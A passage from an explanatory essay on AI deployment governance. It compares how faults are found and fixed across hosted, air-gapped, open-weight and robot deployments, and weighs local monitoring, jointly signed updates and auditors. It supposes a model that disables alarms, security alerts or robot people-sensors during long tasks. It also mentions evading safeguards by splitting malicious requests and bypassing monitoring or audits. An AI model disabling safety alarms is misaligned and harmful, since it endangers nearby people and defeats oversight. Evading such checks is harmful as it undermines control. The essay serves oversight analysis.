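Holding the weights makes independent testing easier. A hospital can certify one version and know that nobody will replace it. Guo and colleagues needed open weights to trace how retraining overrides a model's refusals. Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights, so they depend more on what Anthropic chooses to test and publish.

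The broadest argument for customer control is that a few companies shouldn't decide what everyone may do with AI. Customer-held copies spread that decision among many more people, but developers still have influence. In the Ollama survey, three model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, led the rankings under every counting method the researchers used. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion", in which thousands of operators are responsible for the copies while everyone depends on a few laboratories for the models. Those laboratories could also stop publishing weights.

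Customer control protects a newspaper from its government, but giving a copy to a powerful customer can concentrate power as well. The Malian platform could produce an intelligence file on any phone number without a warrant. Because the models ran locally, no outside company could see this use or refuse to serve it.

### One dangerous fault in five places

Three months after a model's release, researchers testing it might discover that during long tasks it sometimes switches off an alarm that keeps interrupting it. In an office it could silence a security alert, and in a robot it could disable the sensor that detects people nearby. The table shows the likely response in each arrangement, with times estimated from how the products work.

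| Arrangement | Who learns of it | Who can act | How fast | Who can confirm the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted service | Developer, from the researchers or its logs | Developer or cloud partner | Hours to add a filter or restore an old version; weeks for new weights | Developer; outsiders can repeat the test through the service |
| Managed equipment | Developer and cloud company, from the researchers; customer, from local incidents | Cloud company; customer by switching it off | Hours to days, if the management link works | Cloud company and customer |
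| Air-gapped copy | Customer, if someone warns it | Customer; supplier by delivering an update | Minutes to stop it; weeks or months to replace it | Customer |
| Open weights | Any holder who hears the news | Each holder | From minutes to never | Each holder, for its own copy |
| Robot | Manufacturer, from the developer, its logs or an accident | Manufacturer; owner by switching it off | Days to weeks, or longer if it rarely connects | Manufacturer, through records and physical tests |

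Operators of isolated copies are the least likely to discover a rare fault. If the model disables an alarm in one task out of a million, a service that handles 10 million tasks a day will have about ten cases daily. A bank that runs 1,000 tasks a day will have about one case in almost three years, and its staff may dismiss it as a glitch. The service is much more likely to find the fault, but only if someone is looking for the right thing. OpenAI wasn't looking for flattery when it released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

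Confirming the repair takes more work than installing it. Suppose the fault originally appeared in one task out of 1,000. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure if the fault is still equally common, a tester needs n tasks, where

1 − 0.999^n = 0.95,

so n is about 3,000. A developer can run 3,000 office tasks at once on its servers. A robot that needs five minutes for each task would take 250 hours, though a manufacturer could divide the work among many robots. Passing the test shows only that the fault has become rarer in the situations the testers tried.

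If a copy is air-gapped, the developer also has to trust the customer's word that it installed the fix. With open weights, nobody can list all the copies that need fixing.

Developers can repair a hosted service fastest, but a faulty repair reaches customers just as fast. Customers who keep different versions won't all fail at once.

### Monitoring on the customer's machine

The developer could have some control without receiving the customer's data. For example, monitoring software on the customer's own machine could check each prompt and send the developer only a summary, such as 40 requests for malware and three about dangerous viruses that month. With attestation, the developer could also confirm that the software was running.

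Claude Gov already scores prompts for risk, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but Anthropic can't see the scores. Customers have good reasons to object to sending the developer a report. Even a report that contained no prompts could reveal a planned operation if it showed a sudden rise in questions about one country's air defences.

The developer would also struggle to interpret the numbers. The 40 malware requests could come from a criminal or from the bank's own security team, and only someone who reads them can tell which. Attackers also divide their work into harmless-looking pieces, and a count of flagged prompts would miss much of that work. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but its safeguards did less well when he spread the work over smaller sessions.

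Local monitoring is most useful against an employee who misuses the customer's copy of the model, because the customer wants to catch that person too. If the customer is the one misusing it, the monitoring has to run inside a sealed environment that the customer can't break into, because a customer who can read the weights can run the model without the monitoring.

### Joint approval of updates

Another option is to require both the developer and the customer to approve each update. The machine would install an update only if it carried a digital signature from each of them. This would prevent the developer from imposing an unwanted change and the customer from secretly replacing the safeguards. Claude Gov comes fairly close to this, because Anthropic supplies each new version and the Department decides whether to install it.

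But requiring two signatures also lets either party block an urgent repair. The customer might delay because it distrusts the developer, or the developer might withhold its signature during a dispute over money. The parties could agree that either one may stop the model in an emergency or return it to a version both have already approved. But if the developer can do this remotely, it has the kill switch the customer wanted to avoid.

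Joint approval also works only as well as the customer's tests. A ministry with two AI specialists may sign whatever the developer sends. Even a customer with a large testing staff could miss a hidden restriction and approve the version, so joint approval wouldn't fully resolve the government's worry about Claude.

### Independent auditors

A neutral auditor could inspect material that the developer and the customer don't want to show each other. It could read a sample of the bank's flagged prompts, check that the bank was running the latest fix, and tell the developer only whether the bank had passed. It could also test the developer's new version for the bank. The Central African case suggests that outsiders can notice things a developer misses, although those investigators were following a propaganda network, not auditing a model.

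An auditor needs access to be useful, and that access creates risks. If the auditor can read the prompts, a spy or a dishonest employee at the audit firm could too. If it receives a copy of the weights, thieves have another place to steal them from. A military customer would accept only auditors with security clearances, which gives the government considerable influence over who checks its work. An auditor that depends on the developer or the customer for future contracts may also avoid reporting bad news.

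Audits are also occasional, so a customer could comply during a visit and change the settings the next day, unless attestation records every restart and the customer can't alter the record. This auditor would miss a hidden second copy as easily as a licence audit does.
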